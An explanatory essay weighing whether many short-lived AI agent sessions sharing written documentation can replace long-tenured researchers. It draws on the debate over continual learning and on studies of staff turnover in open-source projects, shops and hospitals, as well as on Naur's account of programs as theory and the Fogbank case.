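# Whether many short-lived AI instances with shared documentation can replace long-tenured researchers

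## The argument that documentation can replace experience

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running code and choosing what to do next based on the results. AI companies use agents to write software and, increasingly, to do research. Each running copy of the model is called an instance, and it works in continuous runs called sessions, which may last minutes or many hours. When a new session starts, the agent knows nothing about earlier sessions on the same project except what somebody wrote down. By contrast, two years on a project change both what a human researcher knows and what they notice.

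People who build and study AI disagree about how much it matters that current agents have only weak forms of continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after a model's release. One argument is that it matters little, because many fresh instances with good shared documentation can do the work of a researcher with long experience, just as a company carries on while its staff come and go. If this is right, AI companies could automate much of their own research with agents of the present kind, and forecasts of fast progress do not depend on further invention. Otherwise, those forecasts depend on stronger continual learning.

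### Why a session starts fresh

A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Training adjusts these numbers gradually, and the developer freezes them after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explanatory article from the AI news publication Transformer, gives two reasons for this. New training tends to overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and a model that changed with every conversation would let malicious users corrupt it. So a correction that a user types today doesn't change the weights, and every copy of the model starts tomorrow from the same point.

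The agent keeps what it learns during a session in its context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* likens the window to working memory. Anthropic's current models take up to a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Instructions, opened files, command output and the model's own reasoning all use up this space.

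Models do learn within a context window. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes drafting essays with a model whose suggestions were poor for the first few paragraphs but improved after he rewrote a passage and showed the model his version. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this loss to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories.

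Long projects outgrow a model's context window, and accuracy and recall fall as text accumulates, even before the window is full. Anthropic calls this decline "context rot" in its documentation. Agents can continue work beyond a single window in two ways. Compaction replaces a long record with a summary so that the same job can go on, while handoff notes and project documents pass information to a new session. Every session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins by loading an instruction file that people write and notes that the model writes from users' corrections. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* quotes Anthropic's comparison of the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

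### What a long-tenured researcher holds

A fresh instance is no beginner in the ordinary sense. Training has given it a wide knowledge of programming, mathematics and the published literature, often wider than any one researcher's. What it lacks is project context, the things a worker learns about one particular project. These range from items that fit on one line to items that nobody may be able to state:

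- plain facts, such as where the data are, which command starts a training run and which machine tends to crash;
- conventions and preferences, including what the head of the project accepts as a finished result;
- failed attempts, with enough detail to tell whether an idea was bad or only badly carried out;
- reasons for decisions, without which a successor may undo a choice that looks odd but solved a problem;
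- knowledge of how the parts hang together, so that a change in one place raises a suspicion about another;
- judgement about what to try next, which strange number is a bug and which a discovery, and when to give an idea up.

Notes can omit something because it is hard to write down or because nobody foresaw that it would matter. Patel reports that Claude Code would often reverse an optimisation that he and the agent had worked hard to find, because the compaction summary had left out the reason for it. One sentence stating the reason would have prevented this, but someone had to foresee that it would be needed.

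Judgement about what to try next raises a harder problem. Researchers build this judgement over many attempts, by working out why results differed from what they expected. Some of it may be tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words. Patel similarly says his video editors became very good by noticing many small things for themselves and thinking about what their audience responds to. He adds that they would not have become so good if each part of their work had needed a purpose-built training environment like those developers make for models.

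### The premises

The argument for documentation has four premises.

1. Workers on a project, human or AI, can write down the knowledge that their successors need.
2. A fresh instance can find, read and use this writing at an acceptable cost.
3. Where some knowledge still gets lost, many instances working in parallel make up for the loss.
4. Organisations show that this works: people leave, newcomers read the files and ask around, and the work continues.

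These premises imply that a company could do without any single long-serving member of a project, human or AI. The premise about organisations supports the others by analogy, so it is only as strong as the similarity between a company and a group of agents. A company rarely loses all its staff at once, but an agent project can lose every worker's memory at the end of each session, leaving no experienced colleague to ask.

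No single author seems to have made the complete argument, though several people have put forward parts of it. Ryan Lopopolo's practical report *Harness engineering* (2026) comes closest to the comparison with staff turnover. It describes a team at OpenAI that built a software product in five months without a human writing any of its code. Three engineers, later seven, directed the company's coding agent, Codex, and the product grew to about a million lines. The team learned that whatever an agent cannot reach during a session "effectively doesn't exist" for it. If the engineers settle a design question in a chat thread and don't record it elsewhere, the agent lacks that information, just as a colleague who joins three months later would. The team therefore moved plans, decisions and design reasons into the code repository, where the agent could reach them in every session.

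Lopopolo draws a rule about documentation from the comparison with a new colleague. Lopopolo does not claim that agents with documents can replace experienced staff, and the humans on the team still set priorities and judged results. Lopopolo also says the team does not yet know how well such a system stays coherent over years, which is when long tenure should matter most.

The report is more useful on the difficulty of reading documentation. The team first tried one large instruction file, which failed because it crowded the task out of the context window, gave so many rules that none stood out, went out of date, and could not be checked automatically. A file of roughly 100 lines worked better because it pointed to more detailed documents that an agent opened only when it needed them. Automatic checks and a recurring clean-up agent kept the documents current. Anthropic similarly advises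 keeping Claude Code instruction files under 200 lines, saying that the model follows longer ones less reliably. A new instance therefore has to find the relevant documents rather than absorb everything its predecessors wrote, and somebody has to keep those documents organized and current.

Upkeep also limits how much is worth keeping. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Tribe Has to Outlive the Model*, defends written rules as institutional memory for a team that would otherwise keep losing it. Yet Meiklejohn also removed an automatic check after three weeks of work on it, because its last hundred runs had caught nothing that the ordinary tests would have missed.

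Writing useful notes is difficult. Anthropic observes that Claude must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. The agent also has to guess what a new instance won't know, which means separating what it knew from training from what it learned during the task. Training might improve this skill. A developer could have one instance finish a task and write notes, give the notes to a new instance, and reward the model for how well the new instance does on both similar and unrelated tasks, with a penalty for long notes. This would reward both writing good notes and using them well, but it would do less for knowledge that the first instance never managed to put into words.

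Even a sceptic grants the advantages behind the premise about parallel work. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the chief executive of Anthropic, Patel notes that an agent can read a company's whole message archive in minutes, that copies can share what they know, and that an employer who has vetted one copy can take on as many more as needed. He objects that if agents are so easy to take on, yet employers still pay people more than $50 trillion in wages, agents must be missing something. Amodei answered that large firms are adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology, but that adoption still takes time because a tool has to pass legal and security checks and leaders have to explain the expense to the people below them. The wage figure fits both explanations, so it does little to show which is right.

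Parallel instances help most where a project needs many independent attempts and success is easy to recognise. They help less where each step depends on the one before, and dividing and merging the work takes extra effort. The instances also share the same weights, so if missing context leads one to misread an experiment, a hundred others with the same notes may well make the same mistake.

### The dispute over learning on the job

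Patel has twice used a saxophone lesson to argue that notes cannot replace experience. In the June 2025 version, a student is sent away at the first mistake, and the teacher writes instructions for the next student, who must then play Charlie Parker without any practice. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026, the students write the notes themselves. Each plays for one session and leaves a text for the next, who has never touched the instrument. Patel argues that even with an endless line of students, no text would let one play well on the first try, and concludes that at some point the experience has to get into the brain. He expects the same of many workplace skills, and does not believe that AIs can do whole jobs as competently as humans while they depend on text files passed from session to session.

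The later version is stronger. It matches how agents now work, and its endless supply of students rules out the reply that more instances would solve the problem. But the students lack a bodily skill that no one has ever acquired from text, whereas a fresh instance already has most of its general skill in its weights. A trained saxophonist joining a new band would be a closer comparison. The score and some remarks from the last player would help the newcomer a great deal, though perhaps not enough to play like someone who has spent years with the group.

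Patel concedes that software is a favourable case, because so much of the work already exists as text. In the August 2026 piece he remarks that nothing stops him from starting a software project with OpenAI's agent and finishing it with Anthropic's. His point is about business: customers lose nothing by switching suppliers. With continual learning, he says, switching would be like firing an employee with months of context. For now, though, his remark supports the case for documentation, at least in software, because a different model with no memory of the project can continue the work from the repository.

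In the February 2026 interview, Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the codebase is not among the main complaints he sees about Claude Code. Patel replied that code is an external memory that most jobs lack. Amodei accepted the description and concluded that if reading the codebase into the context window is enough, the model has gained what would take a new employee six months to learn. Their disagreement therefore depends on how much of a job's knowledge already exists in readable form. When Patel asked about his video editors, Amodei said a capable agent would study the earlier interviews, the history of edits and the audience's reactions, and would question the staff. Those sources provide more information than any handoff note, partly because they include people who remember the earlier work.

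The absence of complaints is weak evidence for Amodei's view, because he sells the product and users may not know what they are missing. Patel cited a study in which experienced developers, working on code they knew well, believed AI tools had made them faster when they had become about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that the gain inside Anthropic was unambiguous, and put it at perhaps 15 to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. The study used older models, and neither figure isolates the effect of missing project context.

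Amodei argues more broadly that two existing kinds of learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, and would in any case bring a large part of it. The first is training, which gives a model broader knowledge than any person has. The second is learning inside the context window, which takes the place of learning on the job, though he calls it "a little weaker and a little short term". He reckons that a million tokens can equal days of human learning, since a person would need days or weeks to read that many words.

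Patel pointed out that days of experience fall well short of six months. He spoke of needing windows of 10 million or 100 million tokens for six months of experience, and said users find that models get worse as the text grows longer. Amodei called this an engineering problem, in which the provider has to store and move large amounts of data for each long session and train the model at the lengths it will serve. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long-context inference* treats very long windows as a plausible route to continual learning and estimates that context length grows about thirtyfold a year, with speed and hardware cost as the obstacles. Anthropic's own list of models is less encouraging, since the window stays at a million tokens from Claude Opus 4.6 through Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

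Documentation can work around the limited size of the context window, since an agent can keep a few notes in view and search the rest. A more serious doubt is whether a model can use a large body of text well once it has found it. Research insights build on one another, and a researcher who has absorbed ten of them applies them without listing them, which leaves attention free for the eleventh. Current models handle large amounts of interconnected material in the context window rather poorly. This is some reason to think that part of the learning will have to go into the weights, even if facts and procedures can stay in documents. However, careless updates to the weights damage abilities the model already had.

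In a long comment on Patel's June 2025 post, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the difference Patel describes between human and AI learning is one of degree rather than kind. He said people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that a model could do the same through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a reward. He acknowledged that models judge their own work less reliably and need more examples to learn the same thing. But he thought they were improving at both, and that for most useful tasks something other than an inability to learn on the job was holding agents back.

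None of this means that notes are enough. Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful. But he expected companies to automate AI research fully before their models could learn from experience as efficiently as the best humans. The companies would do this by using far more computation and practice for each skill. If he is right, research agents could do without human-like experience even if documentation never replaces it.

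The participants' forecasts follow from these views. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied below the post, giving even odds by the end of 2028 and arguing that AIs that were already superhuman programmers would speed up the research needed. Amodei said in February 2026 that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, and that most of the economic effect would come without it.

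### What "replace" could mean, and what reading and writing cost

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "replace". It can mean that one fresh instance with good notes achieves as much in a week as one experienced researcher. It can mean that a laboratory gets as much research for the same money. Or it can mean that the laboratory gets as much research done in a month, however many instances it runs and whatever it pays for them.

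Suppose, with invented figures, that an instance does 30% of an experienced researcher's work at 5% of the price. One instance can't replace the researcher, but the same money buys six times as much research. Four instances would together produce 120% of the researcher's monthly output, provided that the work divides cleanly among them. Patel's claim about whole jobs is mainly about output per worker, while forecasts of automated AI research depend more on how much research gets done in a given time.

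A simple model shows what fresh starts cost in time. Let *T* be the length of a session, *r* the time an instance spends reading its way into the project and *w* the time it spends writing notes for its successor. The useful share of the session is

(*T* − *r* − *w*) / *T*.

The table applies this to two cases, and adds what each would mean for a task that takes 40 hours of useful work.

| | Long session | Short session |
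|---|---|---|
| Length (*T*) | 8 hours | 10 minutes |
| Reading (*r*) | 1 hour | 8 minutes |
| Writing (*w*) | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Useful time | 6.5 hours | 1 minute |
| Useful share | 81% | 10% |
| Sessions for 40 useful hours | about 6.2 | 2,400 |
| Total session time | about 49 hours | 400 hours |

Handovers take up a tolerable share of long sessions, and an experienced human also spends part of the day on reading and reports. But in ten-minute sessions, handovers take nine tenths of the effort, so a task that needs 40 hours of work takes 400 hours of sessions. If every step depends on the last, the sessions must run one after another, which takes nearly 17 days without a pause. They could run in parallel and finish in ten minutes only if the task split into 2,400 independent pieces.

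Reading time tends to grow with the project because there is more to know. Shorter notes keep *r* down but may leave out the reason that a later session needs. The context window also limits how much a session can read. If a task needs 600,000 tokens of a million-token window, 400,000 remain for notes. A project that adds 5,000 tokens a day of notes that every session must read will fill that space in 80 days. If only 500 of those tokens are required reading and the rest go into searchable documents, the space lasts 800 days.

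The formula assumes that a newcomer who has finished reading the notes is as effective as the worker who wrote them. Multiplying the useful share by a factor *q*, the newcomer's effectiveness relative to the predecessor's, removes that assumption. At *q* = 0.7, the eight-hour session yields 57% of what an experienced worker would have done in the same time. Amodei's remarks on code imply a *q* close to 1 for work whose knowledge is already in the files, while Patel's remarks on his editors imply a much lower *q* for work that depends on taste. Mistakes in the notes reduce output further, since later sessions lose time discovering that an entry is false and may repeat an entire failed experiment if a warning is missing.

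## What staff turnover does to organisations and software projects

Open-source software is a good place to test whether work continues when people leave. Anyone can read the code, copy it and continue the work, and the public history of changes shows who wrote what and when each person stopped contributing.

### When a project's core developers leave

A project's truck factor, also called its bus factor, is the smallest number of developers whose departure would put the project in serious trouble. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) estimated it from authorship. The study scored each developer's knowledge of a file by whether they had created it and how many of its changes were theirs. The core developers were the smallest group who together were the main authors of at least half the files. A developer counted as gone if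 their last change came at least a year before the project's latest one. A project that lost its whole core counted as surviving if it later gained at least one new core developer.

The researchers took the 500 most popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub in each of six programming languages and kept the 1,932 with a usable history. Of these, 57% had a truck factor of one and 25% had a truck factor of two. In 315 projects (16%), every core developer left at some point. Of those projects, 128 (41%) survived, and in 86% of the survivors a single new core developer was enough.

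At the time of the loss, the surviving projects were much like those that failed, though somewhat younger, with a median age of three years against four, and slightly smaller. In about half of the surviving projects, the people who took over had all contributed before, while in 41% they were all newcomers whose first change came after the loss. Of the 33 who answered a survey, 17 said they had stepped in because they used the software themselves. Twelve said friendly and active owners or members had helped them, and only two mentioned clean, well-designed code. The most common barriers were lack of time and lack of access to the main repository. Documentation was not a separate category among the aids or the barriers.

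The 41% survival rate depends on people's willingness to take over a project as well as their knowledge of it, so it is weaker evidence against the premise than it seems. A volunteer project can die because nobody wants the job, whereas an AI company can assign an instance to it within seconds. The survey supports this reading, but it reached only people who succeeded in taking over a project, so it misses anyone who tried and gave up because they couldn't understand the code.

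Less popular projects do worse. In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects with at least 20 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) and ten contributors. Almost 90% had lost all their core developers at least once, and 27% of those recovered. The projects that recovered were older than the others, the reverse of the earlier result, so age is a poor guide to recovery. Part of the gap between 16% and 90% may come from how departures were counted. Avelino and colleagues' rule counts a departure only if somebody else is still changing the project a year later, so it misses projects where all work stops.

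In both studies, projects survived when somebody new became an expert. The new core developers that Avelino and colleagues identified had worked on a median of 41% of their project's files. These cases show that a capable stranger can start from the code and in time replace a long-serving developer, but not that a project can thrive on people who never stay. The projects that failed come closer to this, because minor contributors kept making changes after the core developers left. The median was 126 changes, compared with 505 in the projects that survived.

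### March's model of a shared code

Turnover can also bring benefits, and the best-known argument for this comes from a simulation. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) models an organisation of 50 people with a shared "code" of procedures, norms and rules. The code corresponds to shared documentation, because people in the model can learn from each other only through it.

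Reality in the model consists of 30 facts, each set at random to 1 or −1. Each person starts with a random belief about every fact: 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. The code starts at 0 for every fact. Three things then happen in every period.

1. People learn from the code. Where the code holds a 1 or −1 that differs from a person's belief, the person adopts it with probability *p*₁, the socialisation rate.
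2. The code learns from the better-informed people, meaning those who are right about more facts than the code is. If most of this group disagree with the code on a fact, the code changes to their view with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*. Here *p*₂ is the code's learning rate and *k* is the number who disagree minus the number who agree. With *p*₂ = 0.5 and *k* = 3, the probability is 87.5%.
3. Each person leaves with probability *p*₃, and a newcomer with random beliefs takes the place.

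March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting. Without turnover, the people and the organisational code always end up with identical beliefs, some of them false, and learning stops. The code ends up most accurate when it learns quickly from people who are slow to adopt its beliefs, because their differing beliefs last long enough for the correct ones to spread.

Turnover always lowers what the average person knows. Its effect on the code after 20 periods depends on the socialisation rate. More turnover makes the code worse when people learn from it slowly, but moderate turnover improves it when they learn fast (*p*₁ = 0.9).

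A small calculation with March's rules helps explain the difference. Suppose the code is right about 20 facts and wrong about 10. A newcomer with random beliefs is right about 10 on average, too few to influence the code. At *p*₁ = 0.9, the newcomer copies the code on about 27 facts in the first period and keeps about three beliefs of their own. Roughly one newcomer in eleven will then know more than the code, because the beliefs they kept are right where the code is wrong more often than the reverse. At *p*₁ = 0.1, the newcomer is right about only 11 facts after one period, and with high turnover will probably leave before catching up. Old-timers know more than newcomers, but the code already contains what they know.

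Turnover matters even more when the world changes. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping each period. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then became no more accurate than chance, because everyone agreed with it and nobody could correct it. Replacing a tenth of the people each period kept its knowledge at a moderate level. A later extension of the simulation, *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, also found that a low level of turnover helped.

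An AI instance that loads the project's documents at the start of a session is socialised almost at once, which is the condition under which newcomers improve the organisational code. But the improvement comes from newcomers who think differently, and March warned that recruits who already resemble the code would contribute much less. Fifty instances with the same weights bring far less variety than fifty different people. Using several models or giving instances different instructions might restore some of that variety.

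March also assumes that the organisation can tell who is better informed. A software test or a proof checker can sometimes settle this, but in much research, most of the work is finding out which of two conflicting results is right. The model also reduces everything worth knowing to 30 entries that anyone can copy. *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model* (Calantone, Zhao and Miller, 2006) lets people learn directly from one another, adds knowledge that no organisational code can transmit, and reports that the results qualify March's conclusions.

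### What turnover costs in shops

Field studies, mostly of simpler jobs than research, measure performance instead of relying on these assumptions. Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, followed the US stores of a large retail chain for 48 months. On average, higher turnover was associated with lower profit margins and worse customer service. The loss was pronounced in stores whose managers tolerated deviations from standard procedures, but higher turnover had no negative effect where managers enforced them.

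This is the best field evidence for the documentation argument, because written procedures seem to have done what experience did elsewhere. However, managers who enforce procedures may also run better stores in other ways. Ton and Huckman limit their conclusion to work that repeats known tasks, and even there the protection may hold only up to a certain level of turnover. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019), a study of 30 divisions of one public agency, found that performance on highly standardised tasks rose with turnover up to a point and then fell.

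A study of menswear shops in China shows where the costs arise. Kuhn and Yu (2019), in *How Costly is Turnover?*, used daily sales from 118 shops with teams of two to seven people. A departure cost the firm about as much as 9.4 days of one employee's sales, or 1.1% of what that person sold over an average stay of 2.3 years. Sales fell at four points, each contributing about a quarter of the loss:

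- around the time the leaver gave notice, when colleagues spent time recruiting;
- just before the departure, when morale dropped;
- after it, if the place stood empty;
- when the new person joined.

Team sales fell after a newcomer joined, even when that person had already worked in the firm and the trade, so part of the loss came from learning to work with new colleagues.

Kuhn and Yu attribute the low total to the firm's staffing policies. Everyone gave two weeks' notice, so the firm could usually hire a successor in time, and the newcomer did much of their settling in before the departing employee left. Only a quarter of departures left a shop short of staff. They add that studies of sudden deaths among chief executives and star scientists probably overstate what ordinary turnover costs. Those studies may be more relevant here, however, because a researcher with years on one project may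 resemble a star scientist more than a sales assistant.

### When many people leave on the same day

Every July, American teaching hospitals lose a cohort of experienced residents, the doctors in specialist training, and take in a new one. Huckman and Barro (2005) studied this changeover in *Cohort Turnover and Productivity*, using five years of admissions. In the average major teaching hospital, stays became about 2% longer and risk-adjusted deaths rose by about 4%, according to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *New Hospital Residents and Increased Mortality* (2005). The effects lasted about six months. The hospitals that relied most on residents avoided a significant rise in deaths, and preliminary evidence suggested that closer supervision was one reason.

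Other researchers have often found no July effect. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* covers 19 studies of the effect, and 14 of them, mostly surgical, found no difference. The residents who start in July are both unfamiliar with the patients and less trained than the people they replace. Only the unfamiliarity has a parallel in AI agents, because a new instance is as skilled as the one before it.

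Monthly rotations come closer to isolating that unfamiliarity. *Analysis of Resident and Attending Physician End-of-Rotation Changeover Days* (Manzoor, Sundrelingam and colleagues, 2023) examined 95,282 admissions at four Toronto hospitals where residents moved to a new rotation each month. Patients whose first Monday in hospital fell on a changeover stayed 0.2 days longer, compared with an average stay of about six and a half days, and were no more likely to die or need critical care. Until mid-2013 the senior doctors changed on the same day as the residents, so a patient could lose the whole team of doctors at once. After the hospitals moved the senior doctors' changeover to later in the week, the extra length of stay shrank from 5% to 2%, though that drop may be due to chance.

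Replacing nearly all of a patient's doctors at once therefore did little measurable harm, which supports the premise. The records and the handover conversation evidently gave the new team most of what it needed. The effect on patients whose doctors did change may be larger than the average, because some of the patients studied had doctors who did not rotate, and the data could not separate them.

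Average results may hide a difference between easy and hard cases. *Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality* (Farid, Tsugawa and Jena, 2021) compared older American patients admitted just before their doctor's last working day, who would probably change doctors, with similar patients admitted several days earlier. Death rates within 30 days were the same, at 10.6%. But among the quarter of patients most at risk, 27.8% of those likely to change doctors died, compared with 26.8% of the others. This difference comes from an exploratory analysis, but it is plausible because a complicated patient's history is harder to pass on.

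Better handoffs can reduce the damage. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* recounts that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30% after residents first adopted I-PASS, a standard format for handing over patients at the end of a shift. Most of the format would work as a written template: how ill the patient is, a summary, a list of actions and what to watch for. But the last step requires both people to be present, because the receiver restates the case in their own words so that the person leaving can correct misunderstandings.

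### How fresh AI sessions differ

*When Does Employee Turnover Matter?*, a theoretical paper on why turnover studies disagree, proposes that the effect depends on how skilled the leavers, newcomers and remaining staff are, which positions change hands, and how departures are spread over time. Agents have an advantage on skill because each newcomer is as skilled as the leaver, but they are at the opposite extreme from a shop on timing and remaining staff.

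| | Menswear shops | Toronto wards before mid-2013 | Project run on fresh AI sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leaves together | Usually one person | Residents and senior doctor | Every instance |
| Who remains | The rest of the team | Nurses and the patient | Nobody, unless humans direct the work |
| Overlap with the leaver | Up to two weeks | A handover at most | None |
| How long the newcomer stays | 2.3 years on average | About a month | Minutes to hours |

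An AI company can reduce some of these differences. It can stagger the sessions so that one instance is always halfway through its work when another starts. It can also keep an old session open to answer questions, but only while that session's context window has room.

Ton and Huckman's result on procedures is the one that applies best to AI instances. A procedure for a known task works even if its user never met its author, as long as someone enforces it. In the stores, a manager who stayed did this, and in a software project automatic tests and checks can do much of it. The result should therefore apply to the routine parts of research, such as launching a standard training run or reporting results in a fixed format. It gives little reason to expect the same for deciding which experiment to run next.

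Kuhn and Yu's low estimate of the losses from turnover does not apply to agents, because it depends on leavers giving notice, overlapping with their replacements and having colleagues who stay. Agents avoid three of the four losses, since they need no recruiting, suffer no drop in morale and leave no post empty. The loss from bringing in a newcomer remains, and it recurs with every session. In the shops it was roughly two days' sales, which is trivial over 2.3 years in the job but would be a large share of a one-week stay. Agents could lose far less each time, because they read much faster than sales assistants settle in, but they also start afresh far more often.

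March's model partly supports the idea that short-lived agents could replace long-tenured researchers. In the model, knowledge can build up in a shared organisational code while individuals come and go, and no one has to stay for long. But the special benefit of newcomers largely disappears if they all think alike. The rescued open-source projects support a narrower claim, that somebody new can start from the source code alone. The rescuers then stayed and built up experience, which a fresh instance can do only through what it writes down.

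Farid and colleagues' results for the sickest patients suggest that total turnover would do the most harm in complicated cases, which make up most of difficult research. Handoffs seem to cause harm in such cases even when the previous doctor can be reached by phone, so the harm should be at least as great when nobody can be asked.

Few agent projects today go that far, because the people who direct them stay, as the engineers did in the OpenAI team that Lopopolo described. That team's product is evidence for combining many short-lived instances with a few long-serving humans, an arrangement much like a well-supervised hospital ward. Removing the engineers too would leave a project with no lasting members, and none of the shops or hospitals in these studies ran that way.

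## Two cases where documents did not carry the knowledge

The strangers who rescued abandoned open-source projects had to develop their own understanding of the code. An old objection to the argument for documentation is that nobody can skip this step, because some of what experienced workers know is never written down. Two cases illustrate the objection: a compiler that one team wrote and another extended, and a material for nuclear warheads that US plants had to learn to make again.

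### The compiler that a second team extended

Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) describes what happened to a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can carry out. One team, group A, had written it for one language and one computer, and it worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly extended version of the language on a different computer, and decided to build on group A's. Under a contract between the teams, group B received the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

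Group B worked out how to fit the extensions in and sent its proposals to group A for review. In several major cases, the proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had and relied on patches that would have destroyed its power and simplicity. Group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. With that help, group B produced the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in group B's organisation later took it over without advice from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that additions of many kinds had made it ineffective.

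Group A had discussed the overlooked facilities at length in the documentation. Group B was highly motivated and had the relevant pages, but didn't recognise that they applied to its own problem. More writing might not have helped, so this case is a bigger problem for the documentation argument than lost or careless notes would be.

Naur's other example is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for several years, starting during its design. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran individual installations had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they regularly ran into problems because they misunderstood the documentation.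 The fault-finders resolved these problems easily.

Naur calls what the experienced programmers had a *theory*, borrowing the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory in this sense can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur lists three abilities of such a programmer that go beyond the documents:

- explaining which part of the outside world each part of the program deals with;
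- explaining why each part is the way it is;
- seeing how a requested change resembles what the program already does, and therefore where it belongs.

Naur's argument that no text can replace a theory depends on this ability to see resemblances. To understand Newton's mechanics, a person must know that force equals mass times acceleration and also see that the law covers both a pendulum and a planet. Naur holds that nobody can reduce such resemblances to criteria, just as nobody can for faces, tunes or the taste of wine. Adding rules doesn't solve the problem, because people can follow a rule intelligently or stupidly, and rules for following rules would need further rules without end. So a reader with a complete description of a compiler's facilities may still not recognize that one of them could handle a new request.

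Naur considers a program alive while a team that holds its theory controls the changes, and dead once that team breaks up, even if computers go on running it. Newcomers can acquire the theory by working closely with people who have it, much as a music student learns under a teacher. He calls reviving a dead program from its documents alone "strictly impossible" and says a new team should preferably discard the code and solve the problem afresh. He concludes that employers should stop treating programmers as easily replaceable and give them permanent positions. By his definition, a project run only on fresh AI sessions would die at the end of every session.

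The evidence does not fully support these conclusions. Naur gives no names or dates, and group A was judging changes to its own design. Haste may have caused the decay over ten years as much as ignorance did. Naur also softens his claim almost at once, saying that revival takes a lot of work and is likely to produce a theory that differs from the original. The rescued open-source projects fit this weaker claim. The case also suggests a remedy that takes fairly little effort, since review by people who held the theory was enough to keep group B's additions sound.

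### The material that worked because it was impure

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some US nuclear warheads. US plants made it in the 1980s and later stopped. In 2000 the government began a programme to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead that needed Fogbank. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left, and the only production facility left was a small pilot plant.

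NNSA recognised the risk from the start. It planned to build a new facility early, practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute material. But it dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. NNSA's own review of an earlier warhead programme listed "we did it before so we can do it again" among assumptions that are often wrong. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems, and a crash effort failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008.

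Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, explained the fault in its own journal in 2009. The military news site TWZ quotes and summarises that account in *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, in a new facility that met modern safety requirements. The new process yielded a purer material than the old one, but the warheads turned out to need the impurity. The original makers had not recorded its importance because they did not know of it. They had seen similar production failures without finding this cause. Once the new team understood what the impurity did, it added the right amount deliberately and checked for it. The new team therefore ended up understanding the material better than the original makers had.

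The public accounts disagree about how much knowledge NNSA lost. *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reproduces a list of questions and answers from August 2009 in which the agency denied having forgotten how to make Fogbank. NNSA blamed the ordinary difficulty of starting up a complex production line, but conceded that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work. The agency had an obvious interest in denying that it had lost the knowledge to make part of a warhead.

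But GAO also blames poor management. The new facility opened about a year late, which almost exactly matches the delay to the warhead, and NNSA interrupted work at the pilot plant to pay for other programmes. Of the $69 million cost overrun, only $22 million went on solving the production problems, while $23 million went on reviving the plan for a substitute and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant ready while it waited. The total therefore overstates what the lost know-how cost by itself.

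According to *Technically Lost*, a survey of forgotten technologies by the blogger criticalmaas, engineers had to redesign almost all of the Saturn V moon rocket's F-1 engine in 2013, although the original blueprints and design documents survived. The first designers had worked by trial and error and did not fully understand some of the engine's behaviour, and many of the parts and tools were one-offs. The survey finds that technologies are most likely to be lost temporarily when there is some combination of secrecy, development by experiment without much theory, dependence on tacit knowledge or special parts, and a break in production.

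Much AI research also proceeds by experiment with little theory, so a laboratory may well have training recipes whose success nobody can fully explain. Still, engineers recovered the know-how for both Fogbank and the F-1, using new experimental and design work as well as old papers.

### Three reasons why knowledge stays unwritten

These cases may not all be proof of tacit knowledge, a term from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how they do it.

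*The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), by the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray, argues that much of the knowledge scholars call tacit is merely unwritten, often because writing it down would cost more than anyone expects to gain. Experts may also share rules so familiar that they no longer mention them, and an outsider then mistakes those rules for a skill that can't be put into words.

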